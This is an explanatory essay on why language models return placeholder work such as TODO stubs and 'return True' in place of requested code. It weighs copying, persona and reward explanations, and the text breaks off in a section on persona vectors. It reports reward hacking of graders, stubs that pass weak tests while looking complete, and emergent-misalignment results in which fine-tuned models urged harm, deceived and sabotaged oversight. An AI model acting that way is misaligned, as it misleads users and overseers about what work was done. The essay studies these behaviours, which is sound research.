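# Do language models leave placeholder work because people do?

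## What placeholder work is and how a model is trained

Placeholder work is output that marks or fills the place of requested work without doing it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes return it when a user has asked for finished work. Examples include a TODO comment in place of code, an empty function, and a proof whose hard half is "left as an exercise". People write all of these too, so one natural explanation is that models learned to produce them from people's writing. A rival explanation is that developers unintentionally taught models to do so later, by rewarding answers that only looked complete.

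A single request can show the main forms of placeholder work. It comes from *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, an article by the maker of the coding assistant Aider about a model that OpenAI released in 2023. The user asks the model to take a method called `_set_csrf_cookie` out of its class, turn it into a stand-alone function of the same name, and update the calls to it. (A class groups related functions and data, and a method is a function inside a class.) The code is already in the file, and Aider picked methods that don't use the object they belong to, so a correct answer is close to cut and paste.

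Here are four replies that fail. The code is illustrative, but Aider reports that the model used the wording "include original method body" in a comment.

```python
# A TODO comment
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    # TODO: add cookie logic
    pass

# An empty body
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    pass

# An elision
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    # ... include original method body ...
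    pass

# A fixed value
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    return True
```

In Python, `pass` is an instruction to do nothing. Every function must contain at least one statement, and a comment does not count. All four replies are therefore stubs, which are functions that have a name and the right form but do not perform their intended task.

### Who can see the gap

The four replies leave the same work undone, but some hide it better than others.

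Anyone who reads the file will notice the TODO comment, and a programmer can also find it by searching. Apple's *Editing source files in Xcode*, part of the documentation for Apple's programming environment, notes that consistent TODO and FIXME comments make future updates and needed fixes easier to search for. Researchers use the term "self-admitted technical debt" for known shortcomings that programmers record in the code itself, often in comments like these. The comments are only for human readers and their tools, since the computer skips them when it runs the program.

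An empty body contains no text to search for, so somebody has to open the function or notice that the website has stopped setting its cookie. The elision comment is easy to see but easy to misread, because it could be a note to the user ("paste the old code here") or a claim that the code is in place. The fixed value is the hardest to catch. Nothing marks it as a placeholder, the program runs, and the calling code gets back `True`, which looks like success. A reader who doesn't know what the function was for may think it is finished. A test will expose it only if the test checks for the cookie or expects an answer other than the one the function always gives.

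Software can do part of the detection. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, a study of code written by small language models, sort function bodies into five classes:

- empty;
- output or trivial statements only, such as printing a message or returning a constant;
- placeholder wording, such as "TODO" or "in a real implementation";
- minimal, meaning a few statements with no branches or loops;
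- logic, meaning branches or loops, or at least three statements of substance.

They count a function body as a stub if it is empty or trivial, or contains placeholder wording. Because this scheme goes by form, it can count a function that should return a constant as a stub and miss a body full of branches that does the wrong thing.

Aider checks the moved method by its size. Python can turn a program into a tree of its grammatical parts, leaving out comments. The new function must have about as many parts as the old method, and the class must have shrunk by about that number. The chosen methods each have more than a hundred parts, so `pass` or `return True` would fail. Aider calls this a basic sanity check, and a function of the right size with the wrong contents could still get through.

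Such a function would be a bug rather than placeholder work, because the model would have tried to set the cookie and made a mistake.

### Gaps in prose and in proofs

Placeholder work also occurs in prose. A model that has to prove a statement for six cases may work through one and write that "the remaining cases are similar". A section of a document may have a heading and an opening sentence but none of the content the heading describes. Readers often cannot tell from the text whether the model did the work.

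Philosophers of mathematics have thought about this problem for human authors. Hamami (2014), in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, builds on a classification by the philosopher Don Fallis. A mathematician leaves an *enthymematic* gap by not writing out steps that he has in mind, usually to make the proof easier to follow. On Hamami's account this requires that the author has actually carried out the missing steps, and that readers can easily rebuild them from what everyone in the field knows. A mathematician leaves an *untraversed* gap by never having checked directly that each step follows from the ones before it. Hamami describes the enthymematic gap as a failure in communication and the untraversed gap as a failure in performance. On the page, "the remaining cases are similar" could be either. (Fallis also has a category for proofs that are simply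 mistaken, the counterpart of the bug above.)

Formal proofs remove that ambiguity. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and its keyword `sorry` stands in for a proof nobody has supplied yet. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a manual page for Lean's main library of mathematics, describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for incomplete parts of a proof while the proof's overall structure stays valid. Mathematicians who formalise a long argument together state the theorems, mark the unproved ones with `sorry`, and fill in the proofs over time.

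*Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, explains that the keyword `sorry` relies on an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) from which anything can be proved, including false statements. Lean issues a warning whenever a proof uses `sorry`. A user can suppress the warning, but the command `#print axioms` still lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, even when the `sorry` is in another theorem that the proof cites. A placeholder `return True` is much harder to spot because no single command reveals it.

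### Leaving out and leaving undone

Elision means leaving out material that the reader already has or can supply. It is often appropriate, and in some settings it is required.

Morph, a company that sells a tool for applying code edits, instructs models never to write out unchanged code and to put the comment `// ... existing code ...` in its place. Blaxel's *Apply code edit* describes a similar service, in which a second, less capable model applies the shortened edit to the original file, so no code is lost. In that setting, a model that copied out the whole file would be violating its instructions and wasting the user's money. But if the user pastes the same reply over the whole file, with no second model to merge it, the code that the comment stood for is lost.

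Whether an omission is acceptable depends on where the reply will be used and what the user asked for. It helps if the omitted material is available elsewhere, but that isn't enough. In the cookie example, the method body was in the file the user supplied, but the reply still fails because the task was to move that body. *How to deal with "lazy" GPT 4*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, contains the plainest version of the complaint, that the model returned truncated code with placeholders after the user had explicitly asked for complete code.

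Mathematical prose is harder to judge. A human author who skips five of six cases may have them in a notebook. If a model has not written them down anywhere, an outsider has little way to tell whether it worked them out, so the practical question is whether the particular reader can reconstruct them. An expert probably can, but a student who asked to see all six cases has not received what they asked for. Counting "..." comments or "similarly" sentences therefore mixes good answers with bad ones, and measuring placeholder work requires knowing the request as well as the reply.

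### Where text and scores act on a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and the explanations for placeholder work concern different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard outline of these stages.

*Pretraining* comes first and takes weeks or months. Developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and filter out some of what they do not want. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of this text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation a little more likely. This stage does not test whether code works, so if a file has a TODO comment under a function's name, the TODO comment is the correct prediction at that point.

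The result is a *base model*, which continues text. Given the first half of a program, it will produce a plausible second half. But it has had no further training to act as an assistant, so it may answer a request with more requests, since lists of requests also occur in the training text.

*Post-training* is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. In one part, called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. The model still learns by imitating text. People write some of the answers and other models increasingly generate the rest, and the model can learn omissions from either.

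In *reinforcement learning*, the other main part of training, the model produces its own answers to a task instead of imitating text. A *grader* scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the grader can be a set of automatic tests. It can also be a human rater who picks the better of two answers, in which case people influence the model through their judgments rather than their prose. Or it can be another model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a model decides whether an answer meets each item on a checklist and combines these yes-or-no decisions into a weighted score.

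Developers alternate between these techniques, testing as they go, so both text and scores influence how a finished assistant behaves. This makes it hard to tell from a placeholder alone what caused it.

A grader is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score from the grader without doing the task the score was meant to measure. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which training maximises, from the true reward, which is often unavailable. The model learns to exploit loopholes in the proxy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in how researchers evaluate models, adds that the loophole can be something the measure never covered.

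For example, suppose the tests for the cookie request check only that the file runs and that a function called `_set_csrf_cookie` exists. Both `return True` and the reply with the TODO comment would earn full marks, and training would make such answers more likely. A human rater who skims the code might well mark the TODO down but let `return True` pass. Whether a placeholder counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the grader. A stub that no grader ever rewarded may be just as useless to the user, but it is not reward hacking and needs another explanation.

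### Three views of the cause

The *copying view* is that placeholders appear because similar human text contains them at that point. The *persona view* is that they appear because the model is simulating the kind of worker who leaves them. The *reward view* is that shortcuts appear because they scored well during reinforcement learning.

Here, a persona is a character with stable traits that a model learns from the people and characters in its training text and can simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas. Its reasoning is that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so a model that can infer who is speaking can predict the text more easily.

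The three views can all be true. Pretraining may have taught the model to write TODO comments, something in the request may lead it to write like a hurried programmer, and reinforcement learning may since have made the habit stronger or weaker. The importance of each could also vary with the kind of placeholder. People often write TODO comments, which fits the copying view, while a fixed return value can pass a weak test, so reinforcement learning may have rewarded it.

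The right fix depends on the cause. If models copy placeholders, developers can filter the training text or write better example answers, and users can clean up the files they give the model. If the model is playing a careless worker, a prompt that describes a careful one might be enough. If a grader rewarded the shortcut, developers need to fix the grader, and rewording the request may do little. A wrong diagnosis could make things worse. For example, a grader that penalises the word TODO and checks nothing else could train the model to leave out the comment and return `True`.

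## The view that placeholders are copied from human text

The copying view explains placeholders by pretraining alone. A model is trained on many functions that stop at a TODO comment and many more that don't, and it learns how often each occurs and in what context. A programming exercise usually has an empty function under the instructions and a released library rarely does, so a model will predict both better if it can tell from the preceding lines which one it is continuing.

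The chance of a placeholder then depends on the kind of document that the text so far resembles:

```
P(placeholder | context) = sum over document types of
    P(type | context) × P(placeholder | type)
```

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that the text so far comes from a document of a certain type, and the second is how often documents of that type have a placeholder at such a point. Nobody gives the model a list of types. The formula roughly describes what a good predictor of mixed text ends up doing, but it is a simplification because the chance of a placeholder also varies within a type.

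Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of tutorials contain a placeholder, compared with 2% of finished repositories (collections of a project's files). If the context fits both equally well, the model writes a placeholder with probability 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. If the context makes a tutorial only 10% likely, the probability is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. The model is equally able to write the function in both cases. Even in the second case, tutorials account for slightly more than half of the placeholders, so a small share of unfinished text can have a large effect.

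These figures assume that the model picks continuations in proportion to their probability. Developers often set a lower "temperature", which favours likely continuations. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T (the fifth power at a temperature of 0.2) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the whole 11% goes to the single word `pass`, and that finished functions can begin in twenty ways with a probability of 4.45% each. At temperature 0.2, the model would write `pass` about 82% of the time, because it is more likely than any single real opening. But if one real opening had a probability of 60%, `pass` would appear about once in 5,000 answers. A model that only copies can therefore leave placeholders much more or much less often than people do.

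### How common placeholders are in human text

Researchers have counted self-admitted technical debt, which is close to placeholders. In 2014 Potdar and Shihab searched the comments of four large open-source projects: Eclipse, Chromium OS, the Apache web server and ArgoUML. The share of source files containing such debt ranged from 2.4% to 31% across the projects, though Xiao, Wang and Kula cite the result as 31%. Paid developers leave these comments too. Vassallo and colleagues surveyed developers of financial software, and 88% of the respondents annotated code to tell others that a part needed fixing later. Wilson (2023), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, reviews a study that found more similarities than differences between industry and open source. He also reports that the word FIXME appears 18 times in a small open-source project he contributes to and almost exactly as often in the much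 larger code base at his job.

For an experiment with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues extracted 36,381 TODO comments from the latest versions of 23,848,176 Python files (*Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, 2024). That is about one comment per 655 files, a much lower rate than in Potdar and Shihab's much smaller sample. Even in their project with the lowest rate, about one file in 42 contained a comment admitting to technical debt.

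Differences in method explain at least some of this gap. OBrien and colleagues counted only comments whose first word is "todo", which leaves out FIXME comments and comments that call the code a hack or a temporary workaround. Potdar and Shihab looked for admissions in any wording. Potdar and Shihab also studied four large projects, whereas the Python files come from 102,424 repositories of all sizes with at least 24 stars (a star is a user's bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub). Correcting for the difference in units would widen the gap, because some files have several TODO comments, so the share of Python files with at least one must be lower than one in 655. Neither study shows how much each difference matters. Since the TODO count misses so many kinds of admission, it is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of how often programmers leave work undone.

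Neither figure can go directly into the formula, because many of these comments are not placeholders. OBrien and colleagues give the examples "TODO: this is hacky", which is a complaint about existing code, and "TODO: add divide by zero checks", which marks work that nobody has done. Only the second resembles the stubs that users complain about. Some stubs also have no comment at all. The functions that the team sampled had a median of 8.5 statements, but the smallest had none.

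The formula also needs rates for text outside repositories, where placeholders are often deliberate. Programming exercises leave the function body empty for the student to fill in, and mathematics textbooks say "the proof is left as an exercise" for the same reason. People who answer questions on programming forums often show only the lines that change and write "rest of your code here" for the remainder, which is reasonable. A chat in which a user pastes code and asks for a change looks a lot like one of these threads. The repository counts don't cover any of this text, so the 20% for tutorials in the example above is still made up.

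People also write placeholders into requests to models. One of the prompts that *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) used to test coding models asks the model to complete a function and return all of the code in a single block. It then shows the required format as a block containing only the comment "# Your codes here". A person understands that this comment marks where the answer goes, but a model that has learned from many such templates has also learned that the comment itself often appears there.

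### StarCoder and "# solution here"

In 2023 BigCode, an open research collaboration run by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released two coding models. It trained the first, StarCoderBase, on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of public code in more than 80 programming languages, together with discussions and notebooks from GitHub. It then trained that model on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder. Both stages trained the model to predict text, without reinforcement learning, so StarCoder's habits cannot come from a grader.

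The tests in *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) included HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that is now old and easy for leading models. Each problem gives the function's first line and a description of what it should do. The model writes the body, and hidden tests check it. The team drew 200 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.2 and reported the chance that a single answer passes every test.

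The StarCoder team found that several of the model's programs were in effect empty, containing only `pass` or a comment such as "Insert code here". It saw failures of this kind in every model it evaluated. *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code* (Li, 2023), the slides of a talk on the project, lists "# solution here" as a common failure.

To fix this, they put two lines in front of each problem. The first was a file name, `solutions/solution_1.py`, in the format StarCoder's training data used for file names. The second was the comment "# Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". With these lines and the temperature lowered to 0.1, StarCoder's score on HumanEval rose from 33.6% to 40.8%.

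The formula offers a natural explanation for this. A function's first line with a description under it could come from an exercise sheet, where the next line is often a placeholder, or from the answers to that sheet. A file in a folder called `solutions` is much more likely to contain the answers. In a blog post about the release, Clay (2023) relays a similar guess that "# Solution here" may come from example and solution code in the training text.

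The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team changed the temperature along with the prompt, and they tried a few prefixes before reporting this one. They give the score but don't count empty answers before and after, so some of the gain may come from better code in answers that were never empty, since the comment describes the implementation as *correct*. On MBPP, a second set of short Python problems, the score was lower with the prompt (49.5%) than without it (52.7%).

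The same two lines had a negligible effect on StarCoderBase. The team could give Salesforce's CodeGen-16B-Mono only the comment, because CodeGen has no format for file names. The model's score fell from 29.3% to 28.1%.

StarCoderBase is harder to explain on the copying view, since it had learned from the same repositories and the same file-name format. Perhaps the extra Python training taught StarCoder to connect the word "exercise" with blank functions, or the `solutions` folder with full ones. Li and colleagues say only that such prefixes are typically specific to one model. A defender of the copying view can answer that every model learns its own mixture of documents. But if any prefix may work on one model and fail on a closely related one, one success doesn't support the view very strongly.

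BigCode published its training data and a tool for finding generated text in it, so anyone could test this view directly by counting how often "# solution here" occurs and checking whether it occurs mostly in exercises. Li and colleagues do not report such a count. They had volunteers inspect samples of files, but the volunteers were asked whether the files looked like normal code written by people, and an unfinished exercise passes that test.

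### Telling imitation from inability

A model may also leave a function empty because it couldn't write it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) describes a way to distinguish copying from inability as explanations for false statements, and most of that method also applies to placeholders.

Lin and colleagues start from two wrong answers by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Asked for 1241 × 123, it gave 14812 (the right answer is 152,643). People rarely write that number after that question, so the error came from the model not having learned to multiply. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. It made this error because it had learned its training text well, and people often write that answer. Lin and colleagues call this kind of error an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is highly likely in the text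 the model learned from.

Model size should affect the two kinds of error differently. A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, so it should get better at multiplication and worse at questions about mirrors. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health to law, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

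But the questions might have been hard for large models for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. This was a serious worry because the team had tested many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and the team wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. They also built control questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception behind them, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, repeats the caution about how the questions were chosen, but adds that the decline with size also appears in model families that weren't used to choose them.

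Lin and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of several true and false answers. Larger models did worse here too, so the result doesn't depend on how the model's text was generated or how people graded it.

A researcher could adapt the control question to placeholders by asking the model for the same function in a setting where people finish their work. If the model then writes it correctly, inability was not the reason it left the function empty. The StarCoder result is a rough version of this control, since two added lines helped an unchanged model solve more problems. The size test could be adapted by giving base models of several sizes the same half-written exercise sheet. If copying is the cause, larger models should be more likely to leave the blanks where a teacher would, even though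 they are better at filling them. The multiple-choice method would let a researcher compare the probability of `pass` with that of a correct body, without the distortion that a low temperature introduces.

### Bugs that people wrote first

Bugs are easier to trace to human code than placeholder work is, because project histories record both the mistake and its correction. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues used such histories in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023). These bugs are mistakes in Java programs, such as writing `>= 1` instead of `> 1`, that a programmer fixed by changing a single statement.

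They started from a public collection of 63,923 such bugs. They dropped every case where the programmer had changed something else at the same time, since that could reveal the answer, and removed duplicates, which left 16,899. For each one, they gave the model the code before the bug and let it continue. Then they compared the continuation with the original mistake and the later fix.

Codex, the OpenAI model that powered GitHub Copilot at the time, reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times, so it was about twice as likely to repeat the programmer's mistake as to write the fix. The other 10,180 continuations matched neither, and about 90% of a sample that the team checked by hand were wrong in some other way. Codex also assigned nearly the same probabilities to the bugs and the fixes.

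Codex could have learned these particular mistakes from public code. The project histories fit that idea, because the bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted longest. Programmers took a median of 265 commits (saved sets of changes) to fix them, compared with 106 where Codex wrote the fix and 121 where it wrote neither the bug nor the fix. A bug that survives longer has more chances to end up in a model's training data. Alternatively, some mistakes may just look right, which would explain why a programmer made them, why nobody noticed them for so long and why a model makes them without having seen the same line. Jesse and colleagues say that understanding the cause would require examining the training data, which OpenAI had not released.

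The largest version of CodeGen reproduced more bugs than the smallest, 4,299 compared with 3,709, which is consistent with the TruthfulQA argument. But the number of fixes rose faster, from 1,911 to 3,296, so the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 to 1.30. Public code contains corrections as well as mistakes, and a larger model learns more of both.

The team then added a single comment above the code, describing what the lines do. The version of Codex above now reproduced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, a ratio of 1.03 instead of 1.96. Both numbers rose because far fewer continuations matched neither. Jesse and colleagues had suspected that comments would steer Codex towards the reliable, well-commented code in its training data, which is the same idea as the document formula. But another model had written the comments with the corrected line in view, so they could have hinted at the fix.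 When the team used comments written from the buggy line instead, the ratio for Codex was about 1.56, still lower than with no comment. For CodeGen and a third family, PolyCoder, those comments made the ratio worse. So it seems that simply having a comment helped Codex, while the smaller models were mostly influenced by its content.

There is also evidence that Codex memorised particular passages. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) tested it on 115 problems from a programming practice website. Given only a small fragment of one problem's description, Codex wrote a program that fitted the full description and passed all the problem's tests. The copying view claims only that a model has learned where lines such as `pass` usually go, which doesn't require memorising particular passages. A line that short cannot show whether a model remembers a particular file.

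### The objection from post-training

Most of this evidence comes from models with little or no post-training, while today's assistants have had a great deal. The main objection to the copying view is that a plausible source in human text doesn't show what causes the behaviour in these assistants. Nearly every phrase a model writes occurs somewhere in its pretraining text. "TODO" would be there whether the model was copying programmers or had learned from a grader that stubs score well, so finding it there does little to show which happened. Post-training can also make any phrase far more or less likely. If a model still leaves stubs after training on thousands of complete answers, it is reasonable to ask why that training didn't remove them.

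Rates of technical debt also don't show whether models copy placeholders from people. In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on code that people write with the help of language models, 73 of them from outside the research literature, such as blogs and industry reports. They conclude that the models often amplify the familiar kinds of technical debt, though they found no standardised benchmark for measuring it. Models could still be copying people, even though a perfect copy would have as much debt as the original. A low temperature can amplify a copied habit, as the example with `pass` showed, and programmers in a hurry may accept code that they would have improved if they had written it themselves.

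Defenders of the copying view reply that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the pretrained model already shows at least occasionally. The model has to write `# TODO: add cookie logic` before a grader can reward it, and it knows how to because people write such comments. This is a good answer to the claim that pretraining is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that pretraining determines how often models leave placeholders, so someone who holds the reward view can accept all of it.

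A stronger reply is that signs of imitation remain after post-training. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including three versions of ChatGPT, on completing code at places where programmers had made mistakes. On average, the models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones (149 and 151), and 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of this code correctly, against 29.85% of ordinary code. Similarly, on TruthfulQA, models with further training, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, did better than the original GPT-3 but still scored well below humans. These results show that training a model to be an assistant does not always erase what it learned from people's mistakes. However, the models are all old now, and their errors were bugs and false beliefs, so the results apply to placeholders only by analogy.

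Copying can also happen during post-training, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. These answers form a new type of document, the assistant's reply. If some of them contain "add your own logic here", the model will learn that assistants write this, and a search of the pretraining text would miss the source.

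## The view that the model plays a careless worker

The persona view holds that a model leaves a function empty because it is simulating a careless programmer. If so, the model should also show that programmer's other habits, which may include skipping the tests and reporting the job as finished. An empty function in one file would then help predict how the model handles the next file, and perhaps how it handles work unrelated to code.

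### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the general idea behind this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the same idea as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, that models learn to simulate personas in pretraining. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

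Post-training refines one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, and users read that character's replies. They compare the model to an author, so traits such as honesty or diligence belong to the Assistant and not necessarily to the model. They don't claim the idea is new, and they credit earlier sources including Andreas (2022), the writer known as janus (2022), and the 2023 article *Role play with large language models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds.

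Marks and colleagues never discuss placeholder work, so applying their model to it is an inference. Their closest remark is that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because such code is not always the most probable continuation. The copying view explains this behavior equally well.

The inference rests on what Marks and colleagues say about training. They predict that when a developer trains a model to give a certain answer to a certain request, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter article on the same work, suggests that the sort of person who cheats on coding tasks is subversive or malicious. If the answer is an unrequested stub, the obvious candidate is somebody careless or in a hurry.

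### What one TODO implies about other work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts a reply with a probability of 0.9 that the writer is diligent and 0.1 that the writer is careless. A diligent worker leaves an unrequested TODO in 2% of functions and a careless one in 30%. After one such TODO, the probability that the writer is careless is:

```
P(careless | TODO) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02)
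                   = 0.03 / 0.048
                   = 0.625
```

The chance of a TODO in the next function rises from 4.8% to 19.5%. Other careless habits also become more likely. For example, if careless workers skip the tests half the time and diligent ones 10% of the time, the chance of skipped tests rises from 14% to 35%, even though nobody has mentioned tests.

If the user asked for a skeleton to fill in later, both diligent and careless workers would write TODOs. If a diligent worker would do so with 95% probability and a careless one with 98%, seeing a TODO raises the probability that the worker is careless only from 10% to 10.3%. The effect of a TODO also depends on the starting probability. If post-training has already reduced that to 1%, an unrequested TODO raises it to about 13%, so the model would probably still write the next function in full.

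The same arithmetic can describe training. Marks and colleagues discuss a view in which each training example acts as evidence about who is writing, making the characters who would have written it more probable. They think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this view.

The prediction about tests does not cleanly separate the persona view from the view that the model copies phrases. The training text includes careless people's files, with their TODOs and missing tests, so a model that copies well would reproduce both together. A better experiment would test whether training on careless work of one kind affects another kind. If training a model on half-hearted translations made it leave more stubs in Python, copied phrases could hardly be the reason.

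The calculation also assumes that careless people write more TODOs, which may be wrong. A programmer who writes `# TODO: add cookie logic` has noticed the gap and told the next reader. A careless one might write `return True` and say nothing. If diligent workers left a TODO in 5% of functions and careless ones in only 2%, seeing a TODO would lower the probability that the writer was careless from 10% to about 4%. The persona view therefore can't give a firm prediction until someone measures which people leave which kind of gap. Stubs without a comment are better evidence of carelessness than TODOs, and they should occur with overclaiming more often.

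### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that training on one habit can change others comes from work on harmful behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding answers that contained security holes the requests had not asked for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a vulnerable answer. Afterwards the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". In an example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, and the reply included the idea that AI should enslave humans.

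The controls matter most for the persona view. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the request presented as educational. The second control resembles the request for a skeleton, since a helpful teacher can write insecure code when a lesson calls for it. (Inoculation prompting, a training method in which the request explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, uses the same contrast.)

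Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, and extended it to advice on eight subjects. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any subject caused misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

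The effect also occurs in smaller models. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* reports it in nine models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), though it was weaker in Google's Gemma models. One of the smallest, a Llama model with a billion parameters, gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time.

The exact rates depend on the grading. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that many answers a grader had classed as misaligned did not look misaligned on inspection. But Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues did, and checked by hand that most of the high-scoring answers were misaligned, so faulty grading is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

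Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and found about as much misalignment as in the version that had. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the new training weakens the model's earlier safety training.

Another explanation does not assume that the model plays a character. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a finding that different kinds of narrow bad training push models towards one shared internal direction for general misalignment. The researchers who found this argue that the broad change fits the training data better and is more stable than a change limited to one task. On this account, bad behaviour spreads because "behave badly" is easier to learn than "behave badly in Python". The spread of bad behaviour does not by itself show that the direction represents a type of character, which is how supporters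 of the persona view would interpret it.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. The original model's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained models' reasoning sometimes mentioned another role instead, such as a "bad boy" persona. The grader supplied only a score, so this persona must have come from the model's earlier training.

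### Does harmless sloppiness spread?

Unlike a hidden security hole, which suggests malice, a TODO comment suggests laziness at most. The careless-worker view needs evidence that harmless shortcuts in one task lead to carelessness in others, and the experiments are less helpful on that question.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that exploited the scoring method instead of doing the task well. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poems and simple code. According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, the resulting models fantasised about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions. The article takes this spread to other behaviour as a sign that the models had inferred a role. But an answer written to fool a grader is deceptive even when the task is harmless, and the behaviour that reportedly spread was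 malicious. A model that had merely learned to be lazy would probably do other tasks badly, not fantasise about dictatorships.

Wang and colleagues came closer when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but they became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. Deception and invention are close to overclaiming, so the result partly fits a worker who cuts corners and then covers it up. But it does not show that a persona caused the change, because the training rewarded cheating and may have taught the models that deception is generally useful.

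Two results from the same work are evidence against the view that the model simply plays a careless worker. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code were notably less likely than models trained on bad advice to answer other questions incorrectly, and more likely to mention a desire for control. Training on bad code therefore did not mainly lead to bad work on other tasks, although the team generated the code examples differently from the advice, which could explain some of the difference.

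The team also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice. Only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. So a coding habit can partly outlast the general change in character that came with it. A model could likewise stop behaving like a careless person and still leave stubs.

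Harmless training data can also affect a model's behaviour beyond what it was trained on. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* notes that training only on unusual aesthetic preferences has caused emergent misalignment. Good behaviour may spread too. In a preliminary student experiment, *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, training on well-behaved answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy. These results make it plausible that sloppiness spreads, but none of the experiments trained a model on work that was honest and harmless but unfinished, then measured how diligently it did other tasks.

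A simple experiment could test the persona view. Researchers would train one model on answers containing stubs that users hadn't requested, and another on the same answers paired with requests for a skeleton. They would then give both models unrelated tasks and count how often each skipped checks, falsely claimed to have finished, or gave up early. If the persona view is right, the first model should do all three more often.

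*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models left out entire sections that users had asked for. In one case, the model ended after its fifth point with no indication that it was stopping early. The researchers call this laziness, but short answers alone don't show that a model has a careless trait. The same models would also have to be careless in other ways under the same conditions.

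### Looking for the careless worker inside the model

Researchers can also look for characters in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding what they call "persona vectors". They prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to show its opposite, and subtract one set of average activations from the other. To test the result, they add it back while the model writes, which is called steering. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used this version:

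```
v = average activation with the trait
    − average activation with its opposite

steered activation = activation + c × m × v / |v|
```

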